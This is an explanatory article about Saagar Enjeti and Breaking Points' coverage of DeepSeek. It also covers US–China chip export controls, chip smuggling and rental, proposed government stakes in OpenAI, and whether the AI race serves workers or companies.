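# Saagar Enjeti on DeepSeek, China and the US–China AI race

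## Who is Saagar Enjeti, and how did his programme cover DeepSeek?

Saagar Enjeti is an American right-wing populist political commentator who co-hosts Breaking Points, a news programme on YouTube that is also released as a podcast. He was previously a White House correspondent for the Daily Caller, a conservative news site. He then co-hosted Rising, a web show from the Washington newspaper The Hill, with Krystal Ball, a left-wing populist. The two announced in May 2021 that they were leaving, and said they had felt subtle pressure under a corporate owner. They launched Breaking Points on 7 June 2021.

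Breaking Points usually pairs a left-wing host with a right-wing one to argue over the day's stories. The hosts have editorial control, and most of the revenue comes from paying subscribers. By 2026 the YouTube channel had about two million subscribers. Ball and Enjeti normally present on Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays. Ryan Grim, from the left, and Emily Jashinsky, from the right, joined in September 2022. They present on Wednesdays and stand in when Ball or Enjeti is away. An opinion voiced on the programme may therefore belong to any of several people who disagree with one another. Its interview about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek seems to have aired on a day when Enjeti was away.

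### What DeepSeek released, and what it cost

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. Bergmann's *DeepSeek*, an explainer for IBM, notes that the name refers to the company, its models and its chatbot. V3, a general-purpose language model, came out in December 2024. The chatbot app followed on 10 January 2025, according to *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich* (2025), a statement to a House subcommittee. R1, the model that caused the stir, came out on 20 January, a public holiday in the United States, according to madiator's *What DeepSeek means for the world*.

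R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further. On many benchmarks it came close to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released a few months before. OpenAI kept o1 on its own servers and sold access, while DeepSeek let anyone download R1 under a licence that allows people to alter it and build businesses on it.

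The most widely repeated number was the cost of training, usually rounded to $5.5 million. It comes from DeepSeek's research paper on V3. Gregory Allen, an analyst who testified to the House science committee about DeepSeek, quotes the paper's count of 2,788,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. A GPU-hour is one such chip running for one hour. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the sum is

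2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000.

To give a sense of scale, 2,000 of these chips running without a break would need about 58 days to do the work.

That sum covers only the final training run of V3. It leaves out the earlier research, including the experiments DeepSeek's engineers used to choose the design, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. Because it prices the chips at an hourly rate, it also leaves out the up-front cost of buying them. The $2 rate is itself an assumption, and at $4 an hour the bill would double for the same engineering. The count of GPU-hours is more reliable, and by that measure DeepSeek seems to have trained a strong model with unusually little computing. But the count doesn't show how much another company, starting from nothing, would have to spend before it could do such a run.

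### The Stargate episode

The day after R1 came out, President Trump announced Stargate at the White House with technology executives. The plan, led by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, was to spend $500 billion on American data centres. GZERO Media's *Will Musk shoot down Stargate?* describes a project of 20 new data centres over four years, with no federal money, although the companies needed power and permission to build on federal land. Elon Musk, who was close to Trump and had a long feud with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly doubted that the companies had the financing, which they disputed. Trump shrugged off the criticism, saying that Musk "hates one of the people" involved (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*).

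Breaking Points discussed the quarrel on Thursday 23 January. The show notes to *Elon Musk Civil War With Altman And Trump* (2025) credit the discussion to "Krystal and Saagar", so Enjeti took part. What he argued is much harder to establish. An apparently machine-made digest on the episode page lists several worries about Stargate: that it lacked government oversight, that it gave "tech oligarchs" a great deal of power, and that AI agents might replace large numbers of workers without the public having a say. The digest doesn't attribute any of these worries to either host. Ball and Enjeti come from opposite political sides and could have agreed on all of them or on very few.

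The complaint about oversight is partly fair, since private investors answer to their backers and the public had no vote on the plan. But the companies needed federal land and electricity, so Washington could have attached conditions if it had wanted to.

The digest also mentions neither DeepSeek nor China, although R1 had been out for three days by then and an American project on this scale was an obvious occasion to discuss the race with China. The digest may not be a fair guide, but if it is, the hosts treated Stargate mainly as a domestic question of who would control the technology and whose jobs it would take.

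### The sell-off of 27 January

Four days later the stock market reacted to DeepSeek, and technology shares were down more than 3% when CNN's *Quest Means Business* (2025) went on air that afternoon. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI models, fell 17%. It lost $589 billion in market value, the biggest one-day loss on record for any company, according to a podcast blurb listed beside *What you need to know about DeepSeek and the AI race*. Those figures imply that Nvidia had been worth about $3.5 trillion the previous Friday.

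Shares outside AI held up much better, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS, so investors seem to have been worried about AI companies more than the wider economy. They had valued Nvidia, and the firms that build and power data centres, on the expectation that each better model would need many more chips than the last. If a Chinese company could come close to OpenAI's best model with a small fraction of the hardware, future chip orders might be smaller than investors had assumed.

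The inference was weaker than the size of the fall suggests. A cheaper method can also make a large stock of chips more valuable, because the owner of the chips can use it to run more experiments and serve more customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made this point about reasoning models and expected access to chips to remain a key driver of success.

The timing of the market's alarm is also curious, because the V3 paper, with its count of GPU-hours, had been public for a month and R1 for a week. By the Monday, though, ordinary Americans were using the chatbot, which had climbed to the top of Apple's download chart. The Spectator's *Is AI the new arms race?* mentions that rise alongside the alarm. Investors may have taken longer to read a technical paper than to notice an app.

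### The interview with Arnaud Bertrand

On the day of the sell-off, two hosts interviewed Arnaud Bertrand, an entrepreneur who comments on China. GoTranscript's *DeepSeek's AI Model Challenges U.S. Tech Giants* transcribes the full conversation but does not name the programme or the hosts. Bertrand's remark that Nvidia "is losing 12% today" dates it to 27 January, before the market closed. One host appears as "Emmeline", probably a mishearing of Emily. The hosts were most likely Ball and Jashinsky, presenting Breaking Points without Enjeti, though Monday is one of his usual days. No credit in the transcript confirms this, so none of the hosts' remarks can safely be attributed to him.

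Bertrand was enthusiastic about DeepSeek. He told the hosts that V3 had cost $5.5 million to train, compared this with the $5 billion a year he thought OpenAI spent, and concluded that DeepSeek had needed "100 times less". Neither host questioned this. The arithmetic is wrong, since $5 billion is about 900 times $5.5 million. More importantly, the two figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI's yearly spending would include salaries, research and the cost of serving its customers, while DeepSeek's figure covers one training run.

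He argued that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to be efficient, and one host brought up the writer Matt Stoller's remark that DeepSeek made the American industry look Soviet. The other host, probably Ball, suggested that many of the best technical minds in the United States end up in financial speculation, whereas the Chinese government had cut pay in finance and so pushed talent towards research. Bertrand liked the idea. He said that DeepSeek had begun as a hedge fund's side project and that its release came less than a year after China's crackdown on finance pay. He called this an interesting coincidence, but admitted that he could not tie the project directly to the policy.

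The hosts put one serious challenge to Bertrand, playing a clip of Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers. Wang said his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, the full-strength version of the H800. American rules barred the sale of H100s to China. Wang offered no evidence in the clip. Bertrand answered that DeepSeek had published a detailed paper, so other researchers could use its method to try to reproduce the result. He said he could not tell beyond that.

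A successful replication would support DeepSeek's account of how it trained the model, but would not show how many chips the company owned. Wang's number is also compatible with the cost claim, although the conversation treated the two as conflicting. DeepSeek could have owned far more hardware than outsiders thought and still have trained V3 for the sum it reported. A cluster of 50,000 such chips could, in principle, complete 2.788 million GPU-hours in about 56 hours.

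The host who was probably Ball then read out a post in which Sam Altman said it is fairly easy to copy something you know works. She later made clear that the post dated from December, before R1. Bertrand preferred the judgement of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called DeepSeek one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had seen. Bertrand thought Andreessen "slightly more of a neutral party" because he is an investor, which is an odd reason, since technology investors also gain or lose by what the public believes about AI.

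The last part of the interview turned to whether companies should release powerful models. The same host asked Bertrand whether there was a legitimate reason to keep AI closed, mentioning lost jobs and the possibility that machines might surpass human beings. Bertrand saw more danger in closed models, because they leave the decisions to a few billionaires whom the public cannot control. With an open model, he said, anyone can have a say. The other host, apparently Jashinsky, added that American technology firms had also proved susceptible to censorship and political corruption. Bertrand agreed, and distinguished DeepSeek's own website, which follows Chinese censorship law, from the downloadable model, which anyone can retrain to say whatever they like, including propaganda against China.

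This is a real advantage of open release, but it is also the source of the danger. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, and someone who can train away political censorship can train away a safeguard against misuse in much the same way. Bertrand answered the question of who should control AI but mostly did not address the host's question about its dangers. He also made the public's share of control sound larger than it is, because the full R1 is far too big for an ordinary home computer and most people would still depend on a company with the machines to run it.

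### Enjeti's own remarks

The programme's episode notes for the following weeks record no remark by Enjeti about DeepSeek, though he may have commented on air, on X or as a guest elsewhere. Breaking Points' *Blue MAGA Meltdown, Trump Influencers Lying To You, Judge Blocks Elon Coup* (2025), from Thursday 6 February, credits Ball and Grim. The Breaking Points notes from 17 March to 11 April do not mention DeepSeek either, though China comes up often. On 25 March Ball and Enjeti discussed the rise of Chinese electric cars, and in April they returned several times to the tariff war. The notes summarise an hour or more of talk in a few lines, so they could easily have left out a passing comment on DeepSeek.

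## Where does Enjeti stand on China, and did DeepSeek show that chip controls had failed?

Enjeti was interested in China long before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. In 2019 he was a media fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, where he and Marshall Kosloff started a podcast called The Realignment. Hudson's announcement of the podcast listed "the arrival of an aggressive and unapologetic China" among the events that had upended conventional wisdom, and Kosloff opened the first episode with almost the same words. Enjeti presumably agreed with the premise of his own podcast, but the phrase can't be traced to him.

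In that episode, Kosloff and Enjeti (2019, *Transcript*) interviewed J.D. Vance, then a venture capitalist and now vice president. Enjeti named China, trade and technology as the three subjects to discuss. When Kosloff asked where relations with China had gone wrong and listed some possible turning points, Enjeti added "Most-favored-nation status". This is the low-tariff treatment that the United States gives most trading partners, and Congress voted in 2000 to make it permanent for China. The remark suggests that he blamed the opening of the American market to Chinese goods, but he was finishing Kosloff's question and may only have been adding to the list.

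Vance made the hawkish claims, saying that America should regard China as it should have regarded Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s and accusing China of stealing American intellectual property. Enjeti neither endorsed nor disputed these claims. He went on to ask how farmers and white working-class voters felt about tariffs that critics said were hurting them.

His later guests disagreed with one another, so they don't settle the matter either. In *The Realignment*, Enjeti and Kosloff talked with the retired general Robert Spalding about his book on a Chinese strategy to undermine American security through America's own institutions. In *The Realignment Ep. 40*, Duesterberg argued to Enjeti and Kosloff that industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries, was not the best answer to Chinese competition.

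### His own words in 2024

Enjeti spoke at much greater length on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2024, a few weeks before R1 came out. While discussing immigration, he argued that a service economy has less work for unskilled newcomers than the industrial economy that absorbed earlier waves. He said the American economy had "long moved past manufacturing". He was open to bringing some of it back, but said that factory work today is not what it was in a steel mill in 1875. These remarks suggest that he did not expect tariffs on China to bring back the old factory jobs in large numbers, though they hardly amount to a trade policy.

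A story he told about Japan may bear more closely on chips. He said Franklin Roosevelt never properly weighed the decision to cut off Japan's oil in 1941. In his telling, State Department officials and some of Roosevelt's advisers made the decision, the president eventually approved it, and nobody understood that it might invite an attack such as Pearl Harbor. This simplifies an account that many historians accept, in which Roosevelt froze Japanese assets and officials then refused to release the money for oil. Enjeti used the story to argue that presidents need people of good judgement throughout the national security bureaucracy, and he did not apply it to China.

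In the same interview he hoped Trump would pursue "no war", and complained that the Pentagon buys very expensive weapons that cheap drones can threaten. Someone can believe all this and still want to compete hard with China in trade and technology. The interview and the early podcasts all predate R1, so they cannot show whether DeepSeek changed his mind. The remarks described here also don't include a position on Taiwan, TikTok or Nvidia's sales to China.

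### Deny China the chips, or sell them?

"China hawk" would be a vague label for Enjeti even if more of his views were on record, because self-described hawks give opposite advice about chips.

Some people want to deny China advanced chips altogether. They argue that China can train its own engineers and read published research but cannot yet make enough good chips, so the United States should not supply them. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Liza Tobin took this view in an August 2025 article, "Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI". Tobin discussed it in *Selling H20 Chips to China Will Come at a Cost* (2025), a podcast from the Center for a New American Security.

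Others want to sell China chips, though not the best ones, so that its developers keep depending on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to that technology. Software written for Nvidia's chips is hard to move to another maker's. Each sale also takes an order away from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, which would otherwise have its home market to itself. Nvidia, which would profit from the sales, makes the same argument.

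Both camps want the United States to stay ahead, but they differ partly over timing. A chip sold today helps a Chinese laboratory at once, while the benefit of keeping Chinese developers dependent would come over many years. Someone who expects the decisive advances in AI soon therefore has more reason to oppose sales. Selling would also bring that benefit only if Beijing accepted the dependence, which it has had strong reason to avoid.

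Enjeti's statements don't put him in either camp. He distrusts big business, which he accused in the Fridman interview of fighting to keep its cheap immigrant labour, so he might oppose a policy that increases Nvidia's sales. But given his story about Japan, he might also oppose cutting China off. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, discussed a modern version of that worry in its *EMERGENCY POD* on the H20, which covered whether a chip ban would make China more likely to invade Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. The parallel with oil is loose because Japan's navy burned oil every day and would have run out, whereas the chips China already has will keep working for years.

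### Did DeepSeek prove the controls useless?

After R1 came out, many commentators in both countries argued that DeepSeek had shown that the export controls had failed. They tended to conflate two claims, which Allen separated in his testimony to Congress. He saw "some merit" in parts of the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but he rejected the claim that developers no longer needed huge numbers of advanced American chips.

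The timing supports his caution. As the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, DeepSeek bought most of its training chips while it was still legal to sell them to China. The first controls came in 2022 but had little effect until October 2023. In January 2025, American companies were only beginning to install Nvidia's newest generation. R1 was therefore a poor test of what China could do without such chips. It was better evidence that the early rules were badly drawn, since Nvidia could comply with them and still sell China a chip good enough to train V3.

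Arnaud Bertrand argued that scarcity forced DeepSeek to be efficient, and he is partly right. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips more slowly, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to get around this. But Allen traced some of the company's methods to High-Flyer, whose staff already had experience in machine learning and in getting the most out of their computers.

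Even if Bertrand were wholly right, the controls could still have been useful. Engineers who spend months working around a slow connection have less time for other work. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could apply them to a much larger stock of chips.

Alexandr Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s would matter if true, because selling those chips to China was illegal, but the evidence for it is thin. According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek had spoken of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Within days of Wang's remark, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 but also the H800 and H20, both of which Nvidia had sold to China legally. Wang may have heard a similar number and assumed all the chips were H100s.

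Later discoveries make the general suspicion more plausible. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had detected the "fingerprints" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, in Chinese models. But a Chinese company could have used such chips by renting them abroad, which was legal for most of 2026, and a finding about models in 2026 is weak evidence of what DeepSeek owned when Wang spoke.

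### Washington's changes of course

Since DeepSeek, American policy has swung between denying China advanced chips and selling them. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the tighter rules of 2023. The H20 is much weaker than the H100 for training but good at running finished models. Reasoning models such as R1 need a lot of computing to run because they write out so many steps.

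In August the administration reversed itself and agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. GBH's *Trump’s AI chip deal sparks legal questions* (2025) discussed whether this was lawful. The question arises because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The fee also made little sense as security policy. If the chips would help the Chinese military, a payment to the Treasury doesn't change that, and if they are harmless, there was no reason to ban them in April.

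The sales did not go smoothly. Hill reports in *U.S. Takes 10% Stake in Intel and Nvidia Halts H20 Production* that before the end of August Nvidia had stopped making the H20 for China and was planning a replacement based on Blackwell. Beijing was meanwhile pressing for self-sufficiency.

Trump went further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Unlike the H20, this was a full-strength chip, and one guest on ChinaTalk's second *EMERGENCY POD* called the decision "a disaster". Just hours earlier, a federal prosecutor in Texas had announced the interception of $160 million worth of smuggled H100s and H200s.

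Then Beijing blocked imports of the H200, a decision Allen discusses in *The Future of Nvidia’s H200 in China*. Washington had offered China a better chip than any it had been able to buy legally for years. Beijing may have been bargaining or protecting Huawei's orders, and Chinese companies might have bought the chips gladly if left to themselves. But the decision is awkward for those who want to sell chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology, because that strategy can't work if the Chinese government can stop the chips at the border.

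### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies had other ways to get computing power. Smugglers brought some chips into China, and Chinese developers could rent others over the internet from data centres abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

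Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, a later SemiAnalysis article, that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is about 750,000 chips. Smuggling on that scale would be hard to reconcile with the long-standing position of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that there was no evidence of smuggling.

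The rules did allow Chinese companies to rent chips. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, Grunewald reports. American investigators also suspect it of smuggling. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that Washington had chosen, for good reasons, a system that included the large data centres serving Chinese companies from Malaysia. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found in November 2026 that two of Nvidia's Californian customers had Chinese owners. This gave China potential access to the chips, though ownership alone does not show that anyone in China used them.

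In the middle of that month the Commerce Department moved against the rental route with a rule requiring licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries. The politics had shifted quickly after Huang resigned over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, though he returned to Nvidia within weeks. Chinese experts quoted in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, called the affair a pretext for restrictions that Washington had long wanted.

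The early reaction suggests that the rented chips mattered a great deal. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, and says the new rules will probably slow the development of Chinese AI models. Companies have an interest in saying that a rule will hurt them, but these warnings would be strange if DeepSeek had shown that a few thousand old chips were enough.

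### A wide gap in chips and a narrow one in models

One estimate for 2026 gives the United States 6.89 million chips, counted as equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a powerful Blackwell chip. It gives Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. The American lead in new chips is therefore

6,890,000 ÷ 160,000 ≈ 43 at the low end, and
6,890,000 ÷ 62,000 ≈ 111 at the high end.

Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. The gap would probably be much larger if chips were all that mattered.

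Part of the answer is that China has more chips than Huawei makes. The estimate leaves out older Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally, as well as those they smuggled in or rented. Following also takes fewer resources than leading, because a laboratory that knows a method works can skip many of the failed experiments. And comparing each country's best model leaves out much of what chips are used for. A company with 50 times as many chips could serve far more customers and run far more AI agents at once, even if its model were only slightly better.

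Nvidia replies that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking by giving Huawei a protected market. This is probably partly right. Kok and colleagues describe Chinese firms turning to home-grown chips as the new American rules take effect, and firms that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy elsewhere. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry before Washington imposed these controls, and still wanted one when Trump offered the H200. The low estimate for Huawei also comes four years after the first controls, so whatever push they gave Chinese chipmaking has not yet made up for the chips they kept out. The case for denying China Nvidia's chips grows stronger the longer Huawei takes to make good chips in large numbers.

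## Does the race with China serve American workers or AI companies?

On 8 June 2026 Enjeti brought up DeepSeek on Breaking Points as something Washington might ban to protect American companies. His remark belongs to a broader populist argument about who gains from the race with China:

1. AI companies and their investors warn that China will overtake the United States.
2. The government responds with money, building permits or lighter rules.
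3. The companies' owners keep most of the gains.
4. Workers lose jobs to AI and pay higher power bills because of the data centres.

Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported on the day of the sell-off that Andreessen had compared R1 to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. Lina Khan (2025), who had just stepped down as the country's chief antitrust enforcer, guessed in *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* that he made the comparison because he wanted Washington "to flood private industry with capital".

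The government has helped AI companies. Data & Society (2026) describes federal officials reducing the risk of building data centres, opening foreign markets to American AI and buying shares in important suppliers. It is harder to show that warnings about China caused this, because politicians also want the investment for its own sake.

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, describe a loop in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, and people then cite the spending and restrictions as proof of the race. They note that American officials called for faster construction in response to R1, even though the model needed little computing. This looks suspicious, since the officials would surely have demanded the same thing if R1 had needed a great deal of computing. But they may have been right, because greater efficiency doesn't make chips less useful.

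### OpenAI's offer of shares

Enjeti himself commented while discussing Sam Altman's proposal to give the government part of OpenAI, which the reporter Jeff Stein had revealed a few days earlier. According to Stein's report for NOTUS, *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, Altman first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025. AI companies would give up shares voluntarily, and the government might pay the returns to American households. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was not in such talks. In NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives*, the president confirmed the discussions and predicted that Americans would like AI better if they shared in its success.

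Ball and Enjeti interviewed Stein the following Monday in Breaking Points' *Chips Stocks Hammered, Trump Floats Gov Stake In AI Companies* (2026). The transcript does not label the speakers, but one answer is clearly Enjeti's because it follows a question that addresses him by name.

Stein wondered why any company would volunteer to give up billions of dollars. One host, probably Ball, suspected that OpenAI feared a crash and wanted to secure a bailout. Stein was not fully convinced, since the government would have paid nothing for its shares and would have no investment to recover. He suggested that OpenAI might be trying to head off regulation. If the public received payments from AI profits, any rule that reduced the profits would also reduce the payments.

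Enjeti added that OpenAI might want to become "too big to fail" and entrench itself with the government. Officials would then favour the American companies and keep them in business, he said, "maybe in the future, even banning cheaper Chinese AI", such as DeepSeek. He described such a ban, usually a hawkish proposal, as a favour to American companies. He was guessing at motives, and he did not say whether he would support a ban for security reasons.

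The worry about a bailout doesn't depend much on whether the government owns shares in the industry. One of the hosts said earlier in the episode that a collapse in chip stocks could push the country into recession. If so, Washington would have a strong reason to rescue the industry either way.

The danger to regulation is more serious. By July the proposal was for the government to take a 5% stake in OpenAI, though the talks were still preliminary. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the government would then have a financial interest in its own decision about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Enjeti's suggestion about DeepSeek involves the same conflict of interest. If the government forbade American companies to offer DeepSeek's models, it would be protecting OpenAI from a competitor, and American businesses that preferred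 the cheaper product would have to pay more.

### How much would the public get?

Altman had in mind a mixture of Trump Accounts, which are savings accounts for children, and the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to Semafor. The Alaskan fund invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. Stein told the hosts that OpenAI might be worth a trillion dollars when it went public. At that value, and with about 340 million Americans, a 5% stake comes to

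5% × $1 trillion = $50 billion, or about $147 per person.

A fund that kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value each year would send each person about $6 a year. The payment would grow if other companies joined or if the shares rose, as Intel's did after the government took a stake in it. Even $60 a year would be small compensation for losing a job.

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, wanted far more. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026). Half of a trillion-dollar company would be worth about $1,470 per person and would pay about $59 a year at the same payout rate. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also called for 50% and dismissed a smaller stake as "tip money".

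The two plans would also distribute power differently, as Stein stressed on the programme. A government with half the shares could control the company, while a 5% stake would leave the present owners in charge. Sanders's plan would therefore address the complaint that a few rich people control AI, but it would worsen the conflict of interest, because the government would own ten times as much of the companies it regulates.

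### Layoffs and power bills

The claim that the race harms workers comes mostly from people on Breaking Points other than Enjeti. On 27 February 2026, in *Zohran Flawless Trump Victory, 1st AI Mass Layoff, Anthropic DEFIES Hegseth* (2026), the programme discussed Jack Dorsey's payments company, Block, which had cut 40% of its workforce, citing AI, and whose shares had surged. Ball, Ryan Grim and Griffin Davis presented the episode. Enjeti did not take part, although the episode page credits a quotation to him.

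One host worried that the rising share price would encourage other companies to do the same. The rise also gives managers a reason to attribute cuts to AI that they would have made anyway, so a company's explanation for its layoffs is poor evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced.

China has little to do with a decision like Block's, because an American company that can save money by replacing staff will want to do so even if there are no Chinese AI labs. The race matters more to what Congress does next. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, argues that arms-race logic makes any limit on corporate power look unpatriotic. Lawmakers who accept that logic will find it harder to tax the companies, slow them down or make them pay for retraining.

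Data centres create jobs, but most end when construction does. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026) reproduces a report on a project in Saline Township, Michigan. The state's governor expected the project to bring 2,500 union construction jobs and 450 permanent jobs on site, with another 1,500 in the community. Local votes against the project did not stop it, because the developer sued and the town settled.

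The effect of data centres on household power bills depends on who pays for new power plants and lines. If a utility spreads the cost over all its customers, households subsidise the data centre. If the data centre pays its full share, other customers may benefit, because a large new buyer helps pay for the existing network. State regulators can decide who pays without resolving the debate over China.

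### Is American AI "Soviet"?

Matt Stoller, the antitrust writer whose remark came up in the Bertrand interview, blamed the structure of American business for DeepSeek's success. In his newsletter of 26 January 2025, quoted in META-SPIEL's *DeepSeek and the Satellite of Love*, he wrote that American corporations win through "monopolization and extractive techniques" instead of making better products, and gave Boeing, Intel and General Electric as examples. The Chinese company's cheaper model made him feel that America was "quite… Soviet".

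The comparison is partly about incentives. A Soviet factory manager who met the plan had little reason to improve the product, because customers could not go elsewhere. Stoller thinks monopoly has a similar effect on American managers, who can raise cash by running down their company's ability to make things. Neuburger's *Kings of AI* quotes a related complaint that Grim made in early 2025. Grim wrote that the public had let technology executives become enormously rich in exchange for an industry that would keep America dominant for a century, but the executives had become rich without delivering such an industry.

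These arguments make the warning about China a reason to restrain the companies. If concentration makes American firms complacent, the way to beat China is to break them up or at least stop them from buying their rivals. Khan called DeepSeek a "canary in the coal mine" for the same reason.

But the comparison fits AI developers badly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete hard, and their customers can switch easily. ICLE's *DeepSeek Shows There's No AI Monopoly* argues that R1 showed the leaders' dominance was fragile, though it relies on the misleading $5 million figure. American developers have also stayed ahead since Stoller wrote, if only by months, which is hard to explain if they could no longer build good products. His argument applies better to Nvidia, whose customers cannot easily leave.

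### Nvidia and the AI developers

AI companies disagreed sharply when Trump approved sales of the H200 to China, though the populist argument tends to treat them as one group. Executives at leading American AI laboratories told Albergotti (2025), for *The biggest fear in the AI race*, that they feared Chinese companies would use the chips to build data centres around the world and undercut them. Nvidia would profit from selling the chips, and a price war between American and Chinese developers would hurt it much less than the laboratories because it could supply both sides.

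Nvidia and the AI laboratories each make arguments about China that suit their business. Nvidia says export controls only strengthen its foreign competitors, while the laboratories want to keep good chips away from theirs. The laboratories' fears may still be justified. But a policy isn't necessarily good for the country because an AI company recommends it on national security grounds, since another AI company may well recommend the opposite on the same grounds.

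Bannon attacked the contradiction in a message to Albergotti. "You can’t argue that you need zero oversight because we’ve had a ‘Sputnik Moment’", he wrote, while "simultaneously arming that very enemy". This is a fair objection to the administration, which supported light regulation and approved the sales, but it is less fair to a laboratory that opposed the sales. A defender of the administration could reply that the sales keep China dependent, although Beijing's refusal of the H200 has weakened that argument.

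The dispute also shows that talk of a race does not always help the companies. Nvidia lost access to a market worth billions of dollars because of export controls that Washington justified by the need to stay ahead of China. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* takes a more radical position, arguing that if AI really is vital to national security, it is too important to leave in a few private hands.

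### What workers could lose to China

China hawks have a good answer to the claim that the race is a corporate excuse. Albergotti recalls that American engineers pioneered solar panels, but subsidised Chinese manufacturers sold them at prices American companies couldn't match, and China now dominates the industry. Gregory Allen told him that Chinese firms would lose "hundreds of billions of dollars just to gain market share". If they did the same in AI, American workers could lose an industry before it had produced many jobs. This should trouble populists especially, since many blame the loss of factory work on politicians who opened the American market to China and trusted that everyone would gain.

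The danger would extend well beyond AI companies. Manufacturers increasingly use AI to design products and run factories. If Chinese car makers used it better than American ones, American car workers could lose their jobs.

A policy can also serve workers by making them safer, even if it doesn't raise anyone's wages. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, described Chinese dominance of the world's AI systems as a major concern. A country that depends on a rival's technology gives that rival a way to put pressure on it, and a country whose military has much better AI could threaten its neighbours. Workers have as much to lose from a war as shareholders, and probably more, since they and their children are more likely to fight in it.

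### How would a lead in models reach wages?

The security argument does not show that workers need American companies to have the best model. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, asks what it means to "lead". He points out that one country could have the better model while the other had more robots or made better use of AI in its factories. A small advantage on a test could also disappear with the next release. He thinks people should name the particular capability they fear, such as a cyberattack that American defences could not stop.

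The economic case has a similar gap. If an American developer leads, it can sell more abroad, and its shareholders gain first. Its employees gain too, but it has few of them relative to its revenue. Other workers benefit if the government taxes the profits and spends the money on them, or if AI makes them more productive and their employers have to pay them more to keep them. The productivity gains depend on American businesses using AI well, and those businesses could get much of the gains from a cheap foreign model.

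The host, probably Ball, suggested on 8 June that AI might become a cheap utility that would transform the economy without making its American developers very profitable. She believed that most start-ups were already using DeepSeek. Enjeti was less sure, replying that OpenAI and Anthropic still earned billions in revenue although DeepSeek was available, and that they seemed to have "a genuine technological edge". His point about revenue is a good one, because customers would hardly pay so much more for a product that was no better, but OpenAI's edge does not automatically raise a warehouse worker's income.

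The solar example also supports the hawks less than it seems to, because cheap Chinese panels ruined American manufacturers but helped the people who buy and install panels. In AI, users greatly outnumber developers. Dependence is the better reason to worry about Chinese models, since a supplier that drove out its competitors could later raise prices or cut off customers.

### Amodei's case for slowing down without losing

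In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Bauschard quotes and criticises, that companies in democracies should slow down, but by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. With a six-month lead, they could spend up to six months on extra safety work. If they slowed down for longer, he warned, China could pull ahead and "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

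This is more careful than a simple call to go faster, and it gives a safety reason for chip controls, because a longer lead allows a longer delay. But it also suits Anthropic, which would face weaker Chinese competition. Somebody would also have to measure the lead. The companies know most about their own unreleased models, and each would have a reason to say that the lead was too short to allow a delay.

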